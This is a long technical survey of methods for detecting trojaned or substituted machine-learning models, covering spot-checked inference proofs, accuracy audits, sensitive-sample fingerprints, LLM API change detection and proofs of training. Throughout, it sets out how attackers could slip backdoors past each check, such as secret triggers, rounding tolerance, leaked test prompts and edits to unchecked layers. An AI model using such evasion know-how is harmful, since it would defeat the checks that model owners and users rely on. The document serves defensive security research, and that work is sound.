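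Some systems accept an answer unless someone challenges it. In *TAO*, a protocol by Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), the provider posts a commitment to its answer, and challengers have a set period to dispute it. A challenger has to rerun the model on hardware comparable to the provider's. If the challenger disputes the answer, the two sides narrow the disagreement to a single operation, which takes little compute to settle. But the answer to a triggered query becomes final if no challenger happens to rerun that query.

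### When the server proves only some answers

Because proofs take a lot of computation, several designs check only a sample of a server's answers. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) have an auditor pose as an ordinary user, send requests, and then demand proofs for the replies. They assume that the server can't tell the auditor's requests from anyone else's, and that a cheating server is trying to save or make money and so misbehaves on at least 10% of queries.

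Let α be the share of queries on which the server cheats, d the probability that a proof exposes a cheating reply, and η the acceptable probability of missing the cheat altogether. The auditor then needs

N = log η / log(1 − αd)

audited queries. With α = 10%, d = 1% and η = 5%, Guo and colleagues get about 3,000, which is negligible for a service that answers billions of requests a day.

By the same formula, if one query in a million contains a trojan's trigger and every proof of a triggered reply exposes the cheat, the auditor needs about 3 million proofs. At the 1% detection rate in IMMACULATE's example, that rises to about 300 million. Both figures are optimistic, because α refers to the auditor's own queries. If the trigger is a secret pattern that only the attacker uses, α is zero for the auditor, and no number of audits will find the trojan. IMMACULATE's guarantee doesn't carry over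 to trojans, though this isn't a flaw in it as a defence against overcharging.

Choosing replies at random from the live traffic works better, since the sample can then include the attacker's own queries. If the provider has to prove a random 1% of its replies, each triggered reply has a 1% chance of selection, however rare the trigger is. An attacker would have to use the trojan 69 times to face an even chance of having at least one triggered reply selected. An attacker who needs the trojan to work only once may accept that risk. Penalties for failed proofs could deter a company with money and a reputation at stake, but they would be much less of a deterrent to an intruder who has broken into the company's machines.

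### When the check tolerates small errors

Checks that use ordinary floating-point arithmetic must allow for rounding differences. An attacker can't exploit this tolerance on the input (6, 2, 9) in the small example, because raising B from 2 to 12 is far too large a change to pass as rounding error. The risk is greatest when the model's clean scores are nearly tied. If they were 6 and 5.999, a change of 0.002 would be enough to reverse the label.

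Yao and colleagues simulated an attacker who tried to alter a model's final output by changing the results of individual operations, keeping each change within the permitted error. When the limits came from worst-case theory, up to 2.4% of attacks succeeded on Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. They then set limits from measured differences between real graphics cards. For language models and similar networks, these limits were 100 to 1,000 times tighter. No attack succeeded under them, even after the researchers loosened them by a factor of three, and the check flagged no honest runs. So careful calibration can make this gap small, at least against the attacks they tried.

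FlashProve-Next tolerates a share of bad steps, so it allows small edits to a reply, as Song acknowledges. This leaves room for an attack that needs no trojan in the weights. A host could run the clean model honestly, watch for the trigger in the request with a few lines of ordinary code, and edit the reply when the trigger appears. If the reply consists of computer commands, changing one file name or web address might be enough. A proof that covers every token would catch the edit, but a check that permits some share of bad tokens might miss it.

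### Why accuracy tests miss trojans too

A buyer who can't rule out a trojan with proofs might try testing the model on labelled examples. If one input in a million contains the trigger, the chance that a random test set of 10,000 includes at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.00995,

or about 1%. An even chance would take roughly 693,000 tests.

A tester could also meet a triggered input without noticing it. A face recogniser with an accuracy of 74.8%, like the one that He and colleagues trojaned, makes about 2,520 mistakes on 10,000 photographs, and the payload would be one more wrong name among them. One in a million may also be too high, because an attacker can design a pattern that never occurs in anybody's test data.

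Adding cryptography to the accuracy test doesn't change this. Several schemes let a company commit to a secret model, prove to an auditor that it reaches a certain accuracy on an audit dataset, and later prove to customers that each answer comes from the same model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) shows how a company that sees the audit data in advance can abuse such a scheme by constructing training data so that a model honestly trained on it does well on the audit set and badly elsewhere. In one experiment, the model's certified accuracy on the audit set was over 99%, but its accuracy on fresh samples from the same distribution was below 30%. The proofs were valid, and the model served to customers was the one that had passed the audit. Six of the nine published schemes reviewed in the paper were at least partly vulnerable.

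Luck and colleagues recommend auditing with data that is independent of both the model and its training data. Such an audit would expose the model with 30% accuracy but not a typical trojan, because even with independent data the guarantee covers only average behaviour over the distribution. A trigger that appears in one input in a million can lower average accuracy by at most 0.0001 percentage points, so a trojaned model can pass a fair audit.

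Targeted poisoning of a whole class is much easier to find. For example, He and colleagues started with a traffic-sign recogniser that was 95.6% accurate and produced a version that misread 98.6% of stop signs. If stop signs make up 2% of the test images and the other signs are unaffected, overall accuracy falls only to about 93.7%, which a buyer might accept. Accuracy on stop signs alone falls to 1.4%, so a tester who reports results by class will see the problem immediately. At that 2% share, a random sample of 149 images has a 95% chance of including at least one stop sign.

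In an earlier attack of this kind on collaborative training, poisoning 10% of the data made the model misclassify a target class 99% of the time. Gu and colleagues expected a validation set to reveal that attack.

However, the test has to be specific enough to match the attacker's target. Two ordinary images chosen at random exposed the stop-sign attack of He and colleagues only 10.6% of the time. An attacker could also choose a narrower target, such as stop signs at dusk or on one street, and a table of results by class would then show a smaller drop, perhaps too small to notice. To find such an attack, the tester would have to sort the test images by time of day or by street, and would need a reason to try this. If the attack uses a trigger, the tester usually has no examples containing it to sort.

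## Can an owner tell from outside that a served model was altered?

An owner who kept a copy of the model can look for altered weights without an example of the trigger. Retraining a network to respond to a trigger also shifts its scores a little on many other inputs. The owner can send the same inputs to the kept copy and the served model, and a difference in the answers suggests that the host is running something else. The test requires no proof from the host, who needn't know about it.

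The difficulty is that the two models give most inputs the same label. He and colleagues proposed computing inputs whose labels change easily when the weights change, which they called sensitive samples. A set of these inputs, together with the original model's answers, is a fragile fingerprint: it stops matching when somebody changes the model. (Fingerprints for proving ownership have the opposite aim, and should still match after a thief has retrained the model.)

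### Inputs that react to small changes in the weights

Let W be the weights that the owner is worried about, and suppose someone changes them to W + Δw. For an input x, the network's output number i becomes approximately

fᵢ(W + Δw, x) ≈ fᵢ(W, x) + ∇fᵢ · Δw,

where ∇fᵢ lists how fast output i changes with each weight. This is a first-order Taylor expansion. It drops the terms that grow with the square of the change, so it is accurate only when the change is small.

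The owner doesn't know Δw but can compute ∇fᵢ from the kept copy. He and colleagues look for an x that makes these derivatives large, and define its sensitivity as

S(x) = ‖∂f/∂W‖²_F = Σᵢ ‖∂fᵢ(W, x)/∂W‖².

The F stands for the Frobenius norm, and the formula squares the derivative of every output with respect to every weight and adds up the results.

If Δw pointed in a random direction, the expected squared change in the outputs would be proportional to S. But an attacker inserting a trojan trains the network to keep its usual answers on normal inputs, which pushes ∇fᵢ · Δw towards zero for those inputs. A large S therefore makes a visible difference likely but doesn't guarantee one, and only experiments with real attacks can show how well the method works.

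The owner finds a sensitive sample by projected gradient ascent, starting from a natural image. At each step the owner computes how S changes with each pixel, moves the pixels slightly in the direction that raises S, and clips any value outside the range 0 to 255. The search stops after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the image has drifted more than a set distance from the original. The distance limit keeps the image looking ordinary, so the host can't pick it out as a test. Each image took 3.2 seconds to generate.

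### Why the owner needs several images

In the small classifier described earlier, the score for label B can include a term w·ReLU(t − 8), where t is the brightness of one corner of the image. Suppose the clean model has w = 0 and the attacker raises w to 10. The derivative of B's score with respect to w is ReLU(t − 8), the output of the ReLU unit.

At t = 3 the unit outputs 0 and the derivative is also 0, and B's score is the same whether w is 0, 10 or a million. At t = 9 the unit outputs 1 and the attacker's change adds 10 to the score. So testing an input can't reveal a change to a unit's outgoing weights if the unit is inactive on that input, and a well-made trojan unit is inactive on nearly all inputs.

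Gradient ascent doesn't solve this. At t = 3, brightening the corner slightly leaves the unit at 0, so this unit adds nothing to S and the search has no reason to go on brightening. He and colleagues instead generate a large pool of sensitive samples and choose a few that together activate as many units as possible. Finding the best possible choice is computationally hard, so they use a greedy method:

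1. Mark every unit as uncovered.
2. Pick the sample that activates the most uncovered units.
3. Mark those units as covered, and repeat until there are enough samples.

If three candidate samples would activate 4, 8 and 3 units that earlier samples had not, the method picks the second. In an example with the face recogniser, ten selected samples activated 3,296 of 4,096 units. An attacker who changed only the outgoing weights of the other 800 units would have passed all ten tests.

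In their experiments, He and colleagues computed S for the last layer's weights only. They argued that all existing attacks change that layer and that the output is most sensitive to changes in it. If the outputs are raw scores, each is a weighted sum of the activations h that enter the last layer, so S = r‖h‖² for a network with r labels. The search then looks for inputs that produce large activations just before the last layer. An attacker who altered only earlier layers might still change the answers to these inputs, but the owner would not have designed them to detect such changes.

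### The 2019 experiments

The conference version of the work tested four alterations. One was a trojan in VGG-16, a 16-layer face recogniser trained on the VGG-Face dataset. Two were targeted poisoning attacks on a seven-layer classifier of German traffic signs. The last was compression from 32-bit to 8-bit weights in a seven-layer classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

He et al. drew test sets from a pool of 500 sensitive samples and repeated the experiment 10,000 times. They used only the model's top label, and counted a miss when the altered model gave the same label as the original for every image in the set.

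| Alteration | Missed with 1 sample | With 2 | With 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan | 5.93% | 0.22% | 0.00% |
| Error-generic poisoning | 12.26% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| Error-specific poisoning | 2.20% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Compression | 48.93% | 15.56% | 4.72% |

Compression was the hardest change to detect, and it took eight samples to bring the miss rate down to 0.04%. The test is easier when the service returns more detail. When the face recogniser returned its top three labels, one sample was enough to detect the trojan in every trial.

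Ordinary images can also reveal a change, but the owner needs more of them than sensitive images. The gap was largest for error-specific poisoning, where the owner needed 309 ordinary images or 3 sensitive ones to reduce the miss rate to one in 100 million.

For the trojan the gap was much smaller, with 74 ordinary photographs needed to match 4 sensitive ones. This implies that the trojaned copy had roughly a one-in-five chance of labeling each ordinary photograph differently from the original. The original may already have mislabeled some of the photographs whose labels changed. Even so, this trojan was clumsy. One that changed fewer ordinary labels would probably be harder to catch, but the experiment doesn't show how much harder. The 10,000 repetitions don't show this either, because they varied the test images but not the attack. The 0.00% in the table is the chance of missing this particular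 trojan through an unlucky choice of images.

He and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows the method, generates sensitive samples from the clean model, and trains the altered copy to give the original answers on them. This made the alteration easier to detect. For error-generic poisoning, the miss rate with one sample fell from 12.26% to 4.82%, because the extra training moved the weights further from the original and the owner was using different samples.

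### What the owner has to assume

Like a correctness check, the test can't reveal a trojan that was already in the owner's copy. Even a harmless update fails the test, so the owner has to compute a new fingerprint for every release.

The method guarantees zero false positives, according to He and colleagues, because a network always gives the same output for the same input. In practice, rounding differs between machines, so Docena, Wahl and colleagues (2021), in *Sensitive Samples Revisited*, raise an alarm only when the difference in the returned probabilities exceeds a threshold. If a service returns only the top label, rounding can change the result only when the top two labels are nearly tied. The guarantee does not hold for a language model that picks its words by random sampling.

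The most demanding assumption is that the host answers the tests with the same model it uses for everyone else. Making the test images look natural helps against a host that tries to recognise them, but a host that can recognise the trigger doesn't need to recognise tests. It could switch to the trojaned copy only when the trigger appears. The clean model would then answer every test without the trigger, however sensitive the input. Sensitive samples are useful against an intruder who replaced the file on the host's disk, or a host that serves one altered model to everybody. The owner would need a correctness check on the triggered answer itself to catch a host that chooses a model for each request.

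### Inputs close to a decision boundary

A change in the scores changes the top label only if another label overtakes it. If an attacker's change reduces the top label's lead over the runner-up by 1, an input with a lead of 0.2 gets a new label, while an input with a lead of 5 keeps its old one. The owner can therefore look for inputs with a large derivative, as He and colleagues did, or for inputs with a small lead. *SDBF*, which presents a later method that uses only the top label, analyses the two together and reports that tests based on small leads had clearly outperformed tests based on derivatives.

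*PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) generates images close to the point where the model's label changes. It uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Changing the code alters the rebuilt image smoothly, for example in its style or texture. The method finds the smallest change that flips the model's label, generates many images on either side of that point, and keeps the natural-looking ones. It needs only the model's answers, so a broker who never sees the weights can run it.

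Any customer can also run the tests by getting a few images from a trusted third party and sending them to the service. Each customer gets new images, because a dishonest host could learn the right answers to images it had seen before. The design therefore depends on the third party, which holds a copy of the original model.

Wang and colleagues did test trojans, using three attacks with success rates above 95%, including those from *BadNets* and *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*. Five queries were enough to detect every altered model. With two queries, detection was above 93% on handwritten digits and 97.9% on CIFAR-10. The limits of sensitive samples apply here too.

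Docena and colleagues instead design test inputs for a particular kind of trojan. They describe the network as a set of logical constraints, add the assumption that an attacker has raised some of the weights feeding one label's score, and use a constraint solver to find an input that would reveal the change. In their case study, these inputs exposed trojaned models and didn't flag benign ones. The method is hard to apply to large networks because each ReLU unit can be active or inactive, which gives a network with n units up to 2ⁿ combinations. They therefore start with the combinations that occurred most often on the training data. They also acknowledge that a model that passes may still be compromised, because they build the inputs from one typical example of a trojan.

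### Language models that answer at random

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. Even an unaltered model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a tester has to decide whether an unexpected answer is due to chance or tampering.

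Bai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ESF*, record the original model's 50 most likely first tokens for each test prompt. If the served model's first token isn't among them, they conclude that someone has altered the model. To find good prompts, they maximise ‖h‖, the size of the activations entering the last layer. For a large model, this takes much less computation than computing S, and by the formula above it is nearly equivalent to maximising S.

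In *RESF*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025) send each prompt up to 100 times and count how often each token comes back. They choose prompts for which the original model gives one next token a probability close to 1, but for which that probability would fall quickly if the weights changed. They then test whether the observed frequencies could come from the original model at a different temperature, since an honest host may have changed that setting. When they adapted the 2019 method and PublicCheck to language models, both raised many false alarms and, with one prompt, caught only 11% to 15% of trojaned models.

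The owner needs the weights to design these prompts. Customers of a closed model can't do this, but they can check whether a service has changed since an earlier date. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record the log-probabilities that some services return with it. These numbers vary between requests even when the model hasn't changed, so the test compares averages over several requests. Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log-probabilities.

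*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, B3IT, that works without them. It uses prompts for which two tokens are tied for first place, the extreme case of a small lead. At temperature zero the model should always pick its top token, but when two are tied, tiny rounding differences determine which one it picks, so both appear across repeated requests. Almost any change in the weights breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing. Chauvin and colleagues prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for detecting a small change grows without limit if tokens are tied and falls to zero if one token leads. Tied prompts are easy to find. The tester sends short random prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. This worked on 78% of 131 commercial services.

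A third group of tests checks whether a service is running the model it advertises, since a provider may be sending some requests to a cheaper one. These tests need the advertised model's weights, so they suit open models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that an established test, which compares a set of the service's answers with a set from the genuine model, did no better than chance when the provider replaced 20% of the answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) says an audit must handle such mixtures and use prompts that look like ordinary traffic, so that the provider can't divert them to the genuine model.

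*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for individual answers that the advertised model would have been unlikely to write. Each answer gets a score

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²),

where sₜ is the surprisal of token t (minus the logarithm of its probability under the advertised model), Hₜ is the average surprisal to expect at that point, and σₜ² is the variance. Typical answers score near 0. An honest provider's undocumented settings shift all the scores together, so the auditor first finds the temperature that brings the whole batch closest to 0. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3, and compares the count with those from honest local runs under 16 to 19 different configurations.

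The table gives the main results. AUC again measures how well a test separates altered models from intact ones, and the yearly costs assume hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | Result | Cost | Tested on trojans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | at least 99.6% of trojaned models detected with 5 prompts | 5 queries | yes |
| Hu and colleagues | at least 96.4% of trojaned models detected with 5 prompts | up to 500 queries | yes |
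| Log-probability tracking | AUC 0.915 on small changes | $0.14 a year | no |
| B3IT | AUC 0.9 on small changes | $2.20 a year | no |
| *API-TAIL* | 33% to 100% detection of the main substitutes at a 10% substitution rate | 200 queries, under $0.16 | no |

### What the trojan results measure

Bai and colleagues made their trojaned models by fine-tuning language models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights on 5,000 examples, 500 of which contained a trigger. They also fine-tuned the same models on clean examples. When they retrained the last three layers of the smallest model, one prompt detected 45.6% of the cleanly tuned copies and 47.6% of the trojaned ones, so the test responds to retraining of any sort. That is what an owner wants if nobody should have changed the model, but it is little evidence that the test would detect a trojan that takes only a very small change to install. Hu and colleagues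 come closest to testing this. After ten steps of training on poisoned data, five of their prompts detected the change 98.8% of the time, though the trojan may not yet have worked at that stage.

Bai and colleagues had no false alarms as long as the server's settings stayed within the range that the testers had recorded. When the server drew from its top 100 tokens rather than the top 50, they report false alarms in 11.2% of tests with one prompt and 2.8% with five. The second figure is odd because a stray token from any one prompt is enough to raise an alarm, so five prompts should produce more false alarms than one.

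A host looking for test prompts can easily spot the unconstrained prompts of Bai and colleagues by their perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model. Ordinary 20-token passages averaged about 20, while these prompts averaged more than 5 million. Forcing the prompts to stay closer to natural text lowered the average to 66, but detection with five prompts fell to 93.4%. Detection also depends on keeping the prompts secret. When an attacker had obtained half of them and trained the altered model to answer them acceptably, detection with a single leaked prompt dropped to zero, though the unleaked half still worked almost as well as before.

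The two tracking methods would probably detect a trojan installed by fine-tuning during monitoring. Chauvin and colleagues give trojans as one reason for log-probability tracking, which can detect a single step of fine-tuning, but they tested it on harmless fine-tuning, deleted weights and random noise, not on trojans. Both methods compare the service with the version running on the first day, so they can't detect a trojan that was already there. An alarm is also weak evidence of an attack, because providers change their models often. When Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 services with B3IT for 23 days, 8 services changed persistently. In one case, according to the provider's changelog, the provider had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model.

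*API-TAIL* is the least suited to trojans, because it looks for answers that are strange in themselves, and a trojaned model's answers to an auditor's 200 ordinary requests may not be. It kept false alarms at or below 6.9% on 26 honest services, which is hard to do when their settings are unknown, and under the same calibration two older tests detected none of the main substitutes on short replies. But with default settings and longer replies, it never detected the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform, when that release wrote 10% of the answers, and detected it only 7% of the time at 25%. A lightly retrained trojaned copy would probably resemble the advertised model even more closely than the previous release does.

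## Does proving how a model was trained close the gap?

Every check described so far compares a model, or its answers, with a set of reference weights. These checks don't help an owner who outsourced the training and whose only copy came from a dishonest trainer. A proof of training closes part of this gap by showing how the weights were produced. A trainer who has to prove every step can't insert a trojan through a hidden step, but can still train one into the model with poisoned examples that nobody has recognised.

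### What a proof of training asserts

Training consists of many small updates. Let Wₜ be the weights after t updates, dₜ the batch of examples for the next update, and rₜ the random numbers it needs. Let U be the declared update rule, which covers the network's layout, the loss function and the learning rate. The proof asserts that

Wₜ₊₁ = U(Wₜ, dₜ, rₜ) for t = 0, 1, …, T − 1.

Here W₀ is an agreed starting point, every batch comes from a dataset the trainer has committed to, and W_T is the model the trainer delivers.

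The trainer usually commits to the data with a Merkle tree. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025), the trainer hashes each example together with its label and a record of its source, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one hash remains. About 20 hashes are enough to show that a given example belongs to a set of a million.

The dishonest trainer in *BadNets*, who adds stop signs with stickers to the user's training set, would fail such a check. So would a trainer who changes an update during training or edits the weights afterward. But if an attacker gets the same stop signs into the dataset before the trainer commits to it, the proof will pass, because the trainer did use the committed dataset.

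A proof that the trainer used a particular list of numbers to set the initial weights and order the examples doesn't show that the numbers were random. An attacker can plant a trojan just by choosing these numbers, so the random seed should come from a source the trainer can't influence.

### An untrusted GPU and a trusted processor

The simplest proof would be to train the whole model inside a trusted execution environment, but older ones such as Intel's SGX run on ordinary processors and are very slow at this. Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin (2022), in *GINN*, measured about 1.5 images per second for one image classifier inside SGX, against about 60 on an unprotected GPU. They therefore divide the work:

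1. The trusted processor sets the initial weights and supplies the random seeds, so the GPU can't choose its own batches.
2. The GPU computes the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight, and reports it.
3. The trusted processor clips the gradient, cutting any value outside a narrow range back to the limit, and updates the weights itself.
4. It recomputes a random selection of the gradients and compares them with the GPU's reports.
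5. If it finds no discrepancy, it signs a hash of the final weights and the training data.

Suppose the attacker falsifies k steps and the processor rechecks each step with probability q. It misses a given bad step with probability 1 − q, and misses all k with probability (1 − q)^k. Since one discrepancy is enough to reject the model, the chance of catching the attacker is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^k, which gives q = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/k).

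To have a 99.9% chance of catching an attacker who falsifies a single step, the processor would have to recheck 99.9% of the steps. If the attacker needs to falsify 70 steps, rechecking 9.4% gives the same chance, however long the training run is.

Clipping limits how far each bad step can move the weights, so an attacker has to corrupt many steps rather than replace the entire model in the last update. When Asvadishirehjini and colleagues trojaned a partly retrained ImageNet classifier under mild clipping, the attack took 181 to 280 bad steps, and rechecking 2.4% to 3.8% of the steps would have caught it with probability 0.999. Much tighter clipping raised the number of bad steps to between 1,380 and 2,540, but accuracy on clean images fell from 71% to 57%.

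The rechecks use a shortcut for matrix multiplication. To test whether C = AB, the processor picks a random vector v and compares A(Bv) with Cv. For n-by-n matrices, this takes on the order of n² operations, compared with n³ for the full product. Together with the sampling, this made the system 2 to 20 times faster than training inside SGX, at an integrity target of 0.999. It is still much slower than a GPU alone. For the classifier above, the processor could recheck 1.79 images per second, so at a 10% recheck rate it would keep up with training at about 18 images per second.

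The 0.999 depends on k, which comes from experiments. The attackers in those experiments reported gradients from batches with poisoned images, but a real attacker can report any numbers within the clipping range and might need fewer steps by choosing them better. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues also assume that the users who supply the data are honest.

### Replaying parts of the training

Proof-of-learning, which Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed in 2021, doesn't need a trusted processor. As *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the trainer records the batches and saves the weights at intervals, and a verifier repeats selected stretches of training to check whether they produce the saved weights. To allow for rounding, the verifier has to accept saved weights within some distance of its own result.

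The scheme proved weaker than its seven inventors had hoped, and in 2023 they and Fang published *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. One general difficulty is the distance allowance. Suppose a model has 25 million weights and honest rounding shifts each by a millionth. The overall distance is the square root of the summed squares, or 0.005. An attacker could put all 0.005 into one weight, 5,000 times the usual error, and still pass. A longer stretch between saved checkpoints has more rounding drift, so it needs a larger allowance.

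Su and colleagues tested this kind of comparison, though not the full 2021 system. Their attacker altered the gradients to make a model get chosen inputs wrong, while keeping the change within the permitted distance. On the image classifier ResNet-152, the attack succeeded 60% of the time when the verifier compared weights after every step, and every time when it compared them every ten steps or less often. On the language model Qwen3-4B, the attack failed when the verifier compared weights at least every five steps, but always succeeded when it compared them every 2,000 steps.

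### Comparing gradients

OVIG, a system for auditing training, compares gradients. The provider commits to the weights at the end of each training interval before a public random number selects which intervals to audit. Committee members repeat each selected interval, compute the gradient at their own final weights and at the provider's, and take the difference for each weight. They then compare these differences with limits from honest runs on ten kinds of GPU. The comparison covers the whole distribution, from the lowest percentiles to the maximum, so averaging can't hide a few large deviations.

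The limits exposed all four shortcuts that Su and colleagues tried, such as skipping a tenth of each batch. The targeted attack on Qwen3-4B succeeded on 86% of the chosen inputs without any check, but on none when the attacker had to stay within the limits, even with intervals of 2,000 steps. When the researchers reused limits from a different dataset, the false alarm rate was at most 1.1%. Auditing 5% of the intervals with a five-member committee added 14.3% to the computation in a modelled run of a million steps that trained 24.9 million of the model's weights.

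The 0% success rate applies only to intervals that the committee opens. In another experiment, with no checks, the attacker manipulated 100 of 10,000 steps for each of ten chosen inputs and succeeded on all ten. ResNet's accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%. If 100 such steps fall within one interval, an audit that opens 5% of intervals will miss that one 95% of the time.

OVIG relies on money to cover this case. The provider pays a deposit and loses an amount L if an audit fails. Let p be the chance of detection, η the chance of a false alarm, S the computing cost that cheating saves, V the value of the attack to the provider, and R the fee for the job. Honesty pays better if

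L > (S + (1 − p)V) / (p − η) − R.

With p = 5% and η = 0.5%, the amount at stake must be about 21 times V, minus the fee. This is practical when the motive is to save computing time, but nobody knows V when the aim is to control a company's door locks. Su and colleagues also assume that most of the committee is honest, and they exclude attacks on the optimiser's internal state.

### Rechecking the last layers at every step

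An auditor who rechecks every training step doesn't have to guess which ones to check. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation this takes for language models by repeating only part of each update. In its protocol, Proof-of-Training-Steps, the auditor starts from the same weights as the trainer, freezes the early layers, and recomputes the update for the last layer or last few layers. If the result differs from the trainer's by more than honest repetitions differ from each other, the auditor rejects the step without waiting for training to finish.

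Seddik and colleagues tried this on four models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, with trojans that made the models refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones. When the trainer had secretly poisoned 10% of a batch, checking the last layer revealed it in most of the models. In Llama 3.2, this check detected poisoning only at 50%, though checking a few more layers helped. Verification took as little as a third as long as a training step.

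The method works best one step at a time, because freezing the early layers within a single step doesn't change the correct gradient for the later ones. Over several steps, the trainer updates the early layers while the auditor keeps them frozen, so their results diverge even when the trainer is honest. The trainer and auditor also need identical hardware.

A more serious weakness is that the auditor compares only the last layers. A trainer who knows this could update those layers honestly and edit an early one. The auditor would miss the edit and start the next step from the edited weights. The experiments didn't cover this attack, since their attackers poisoned batches or hid extra poisoned steps, both of which also change the last layers.

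### Evidence from the order of training

Another approach takes less compute because it avoids replaying the training. Language models temporarily fit recent examples better than older ones, so a series of saved checkpoints contains evidence of the order in which the model saw its data. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud used this evidence in a proof of training data, which tests whether the checkpoints are consistent with the declared order.

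Liu and Sharma (2026) explain in *Training Witnesses* why this is poor at detecting added data. If a trainer uses all the declared examples in the declared order but mixes in some poisoned ones, the traces of the declared examples are still there. In their experiments, the statistical test often missed such additions. Su and colleagues got a similar result with their own version of the test. The targeted attack on Qwen3-4B succeeded 86% of the time, the same rate as with no check.

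Liu and Sharma's system records every update and replays about 1% of them during training. It saves a sketch of the weights at each step because saving all of them would take too much storage. To make the sketch, it multiplies each weight matrix θ by a fixed matrix Q, whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors, and hashes θQ. An edit Δ leaves the sketch unchanged only if ΔQ = 0, and Liu and Sharma prove that for a random Q such an edit must change more than a few weights. The sketch at the end of one step has to match the sketch at the start of the next, which stops the trainer from swapping the weights between steps. Each record also includes a hash of the previous one, so nobody can remove or reorder records later.

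For language models of up to 2 billion weights, the system made training on several GPUs take at most 19% longer and use at most 11% more memory. It almost always detected added, removed and substituted data when the amount was large enough for known poisoning attacks to work.

Those test attacks were spread evenly over the run, which favours the defender. By the formula for random rechecks, replaying 1% of steps gives a 50% chance of catching at least one of 69 bad steps, and a 99.9% chance with 688. If the trainer makes one large edit in a single recorded step, there is only a 1% chance that the step is replayed. The fast version also depends on a signing program that runs on the trainer's machine. Liu and Sharma scramble its code and assume that the trainer can't forge its behaviour. A zero-knowledge proof that the program ran correctly would remove that assumption but run more slowly.

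### Zero-knowledge proofs of every step

A cryptographic proof can cover every training step without a trusted chip, a committee or a scrambled program. It uses the same tools as a proof of inference but must cover more computation. If a layer computes Z = WY and G is the gradient of the loss with respect to Z, training needs two more matrix products, GYᵀ for the change to the weights and WᵀG to pass the gradient back to the layer below. Sum-check can verify all three products. The proof must also cover the optimiser's arithmetic, which produces the result that the next step starts from.

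*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presented the first such proof for deep learning. It combined the proofs for different layers and steps so that the prover didn't have to handle them in sequence. According to Liu and Sharma, zkDL takes just under a second to prove each update to a network of 10 million weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects figures on the resources that newer systems use, but these systems ran on different hardware, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

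| System | What it proves | Model size (weights) | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriLoRA | every fine-tuning update | 3 to 13 billion | 122–249 s per update |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | every fine-tuning update | not reported | 16.8–31.2 s per update |
| VeriDP | privacy steps (clipping and added noise) | up to 11.2 million | 0.34–8.5 s per example |
| zkLLMPoT | score on an auditor's inputs | 1.1 to 13 billion | 41–131 s per audit |

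VeriLoRA's proofs take about a thousand times as long as the updates. At that speed, proving a fine-tuning run of 1,000 updates would take 34 to 69 hours. Proving one update of a 7-billion-weight model uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and fits on an 80-gigabyte card only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

Both fine-tuning systems rely on LoRA, which keeps the original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, if B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Proofs of full pretraining at this scale would not benefit from that reduction.

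In Verifiable Fine-Tuning, a system by Akgül and colleagues, the trainer proves for each step that the batch came from the committed dataset, that the update followed the declared rule, and that the step started from the weights the previous step produced. The trainer then merges these proofs into one proof of 4 to 6 megabytes, which a client can check in under 200 milliseconds. The proof can also enforce quotas, such as a maximum share of examples from one source.

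How the batches are chosen and how much numerical error the proof allows both affect security against trojans. In the public mode, a shared seed determines the batches, and anyone can recompute them. In the private mode, the trainer hides which examples it used and proves that they belong to the dataset, but that alone wouldn't show that it chose them at random. The proof also allows small errors from rounding and approximation. If it allows an error of τ in a weight at each step, a trainer who always errs in the same direction could move that weight by up to about Tτ over T steps, so τ has to be small enough to keep the total error acceptable over the whole run.

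Some systems weaken the guarantee to save time. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes two, zkMLaaS and VeriML, that prove only randomly chosen parts of the training, so they can miss a single bad step. zkLLMPoT proves only that the finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor chooses, not that the training updates were correct. The computation this takes doesn't grow with the length of training, but the method misses trojans for the same reason an accuracy test does.

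### What a perfect proof would leave open

If a proof of training took no extra compute and covered every step exactly, a client would no longer have to ask what the trainer might have done to billions of unreadable weights. The client would still have to question the inputs to training: the data, the starting weights, the update rule and the seed.

The starting weights matter most for fine-tuning, where W₀ is usually a model that someone else trained. A proof that begins at W₀ does not cover how W₀ was trained, and LoRA leaves the original matrices unchanged. Unless W₀ has its own proof going back to random initial weights, a trojan in it can remain in the fine-tuned model even when the fine-tuning proof is valid.

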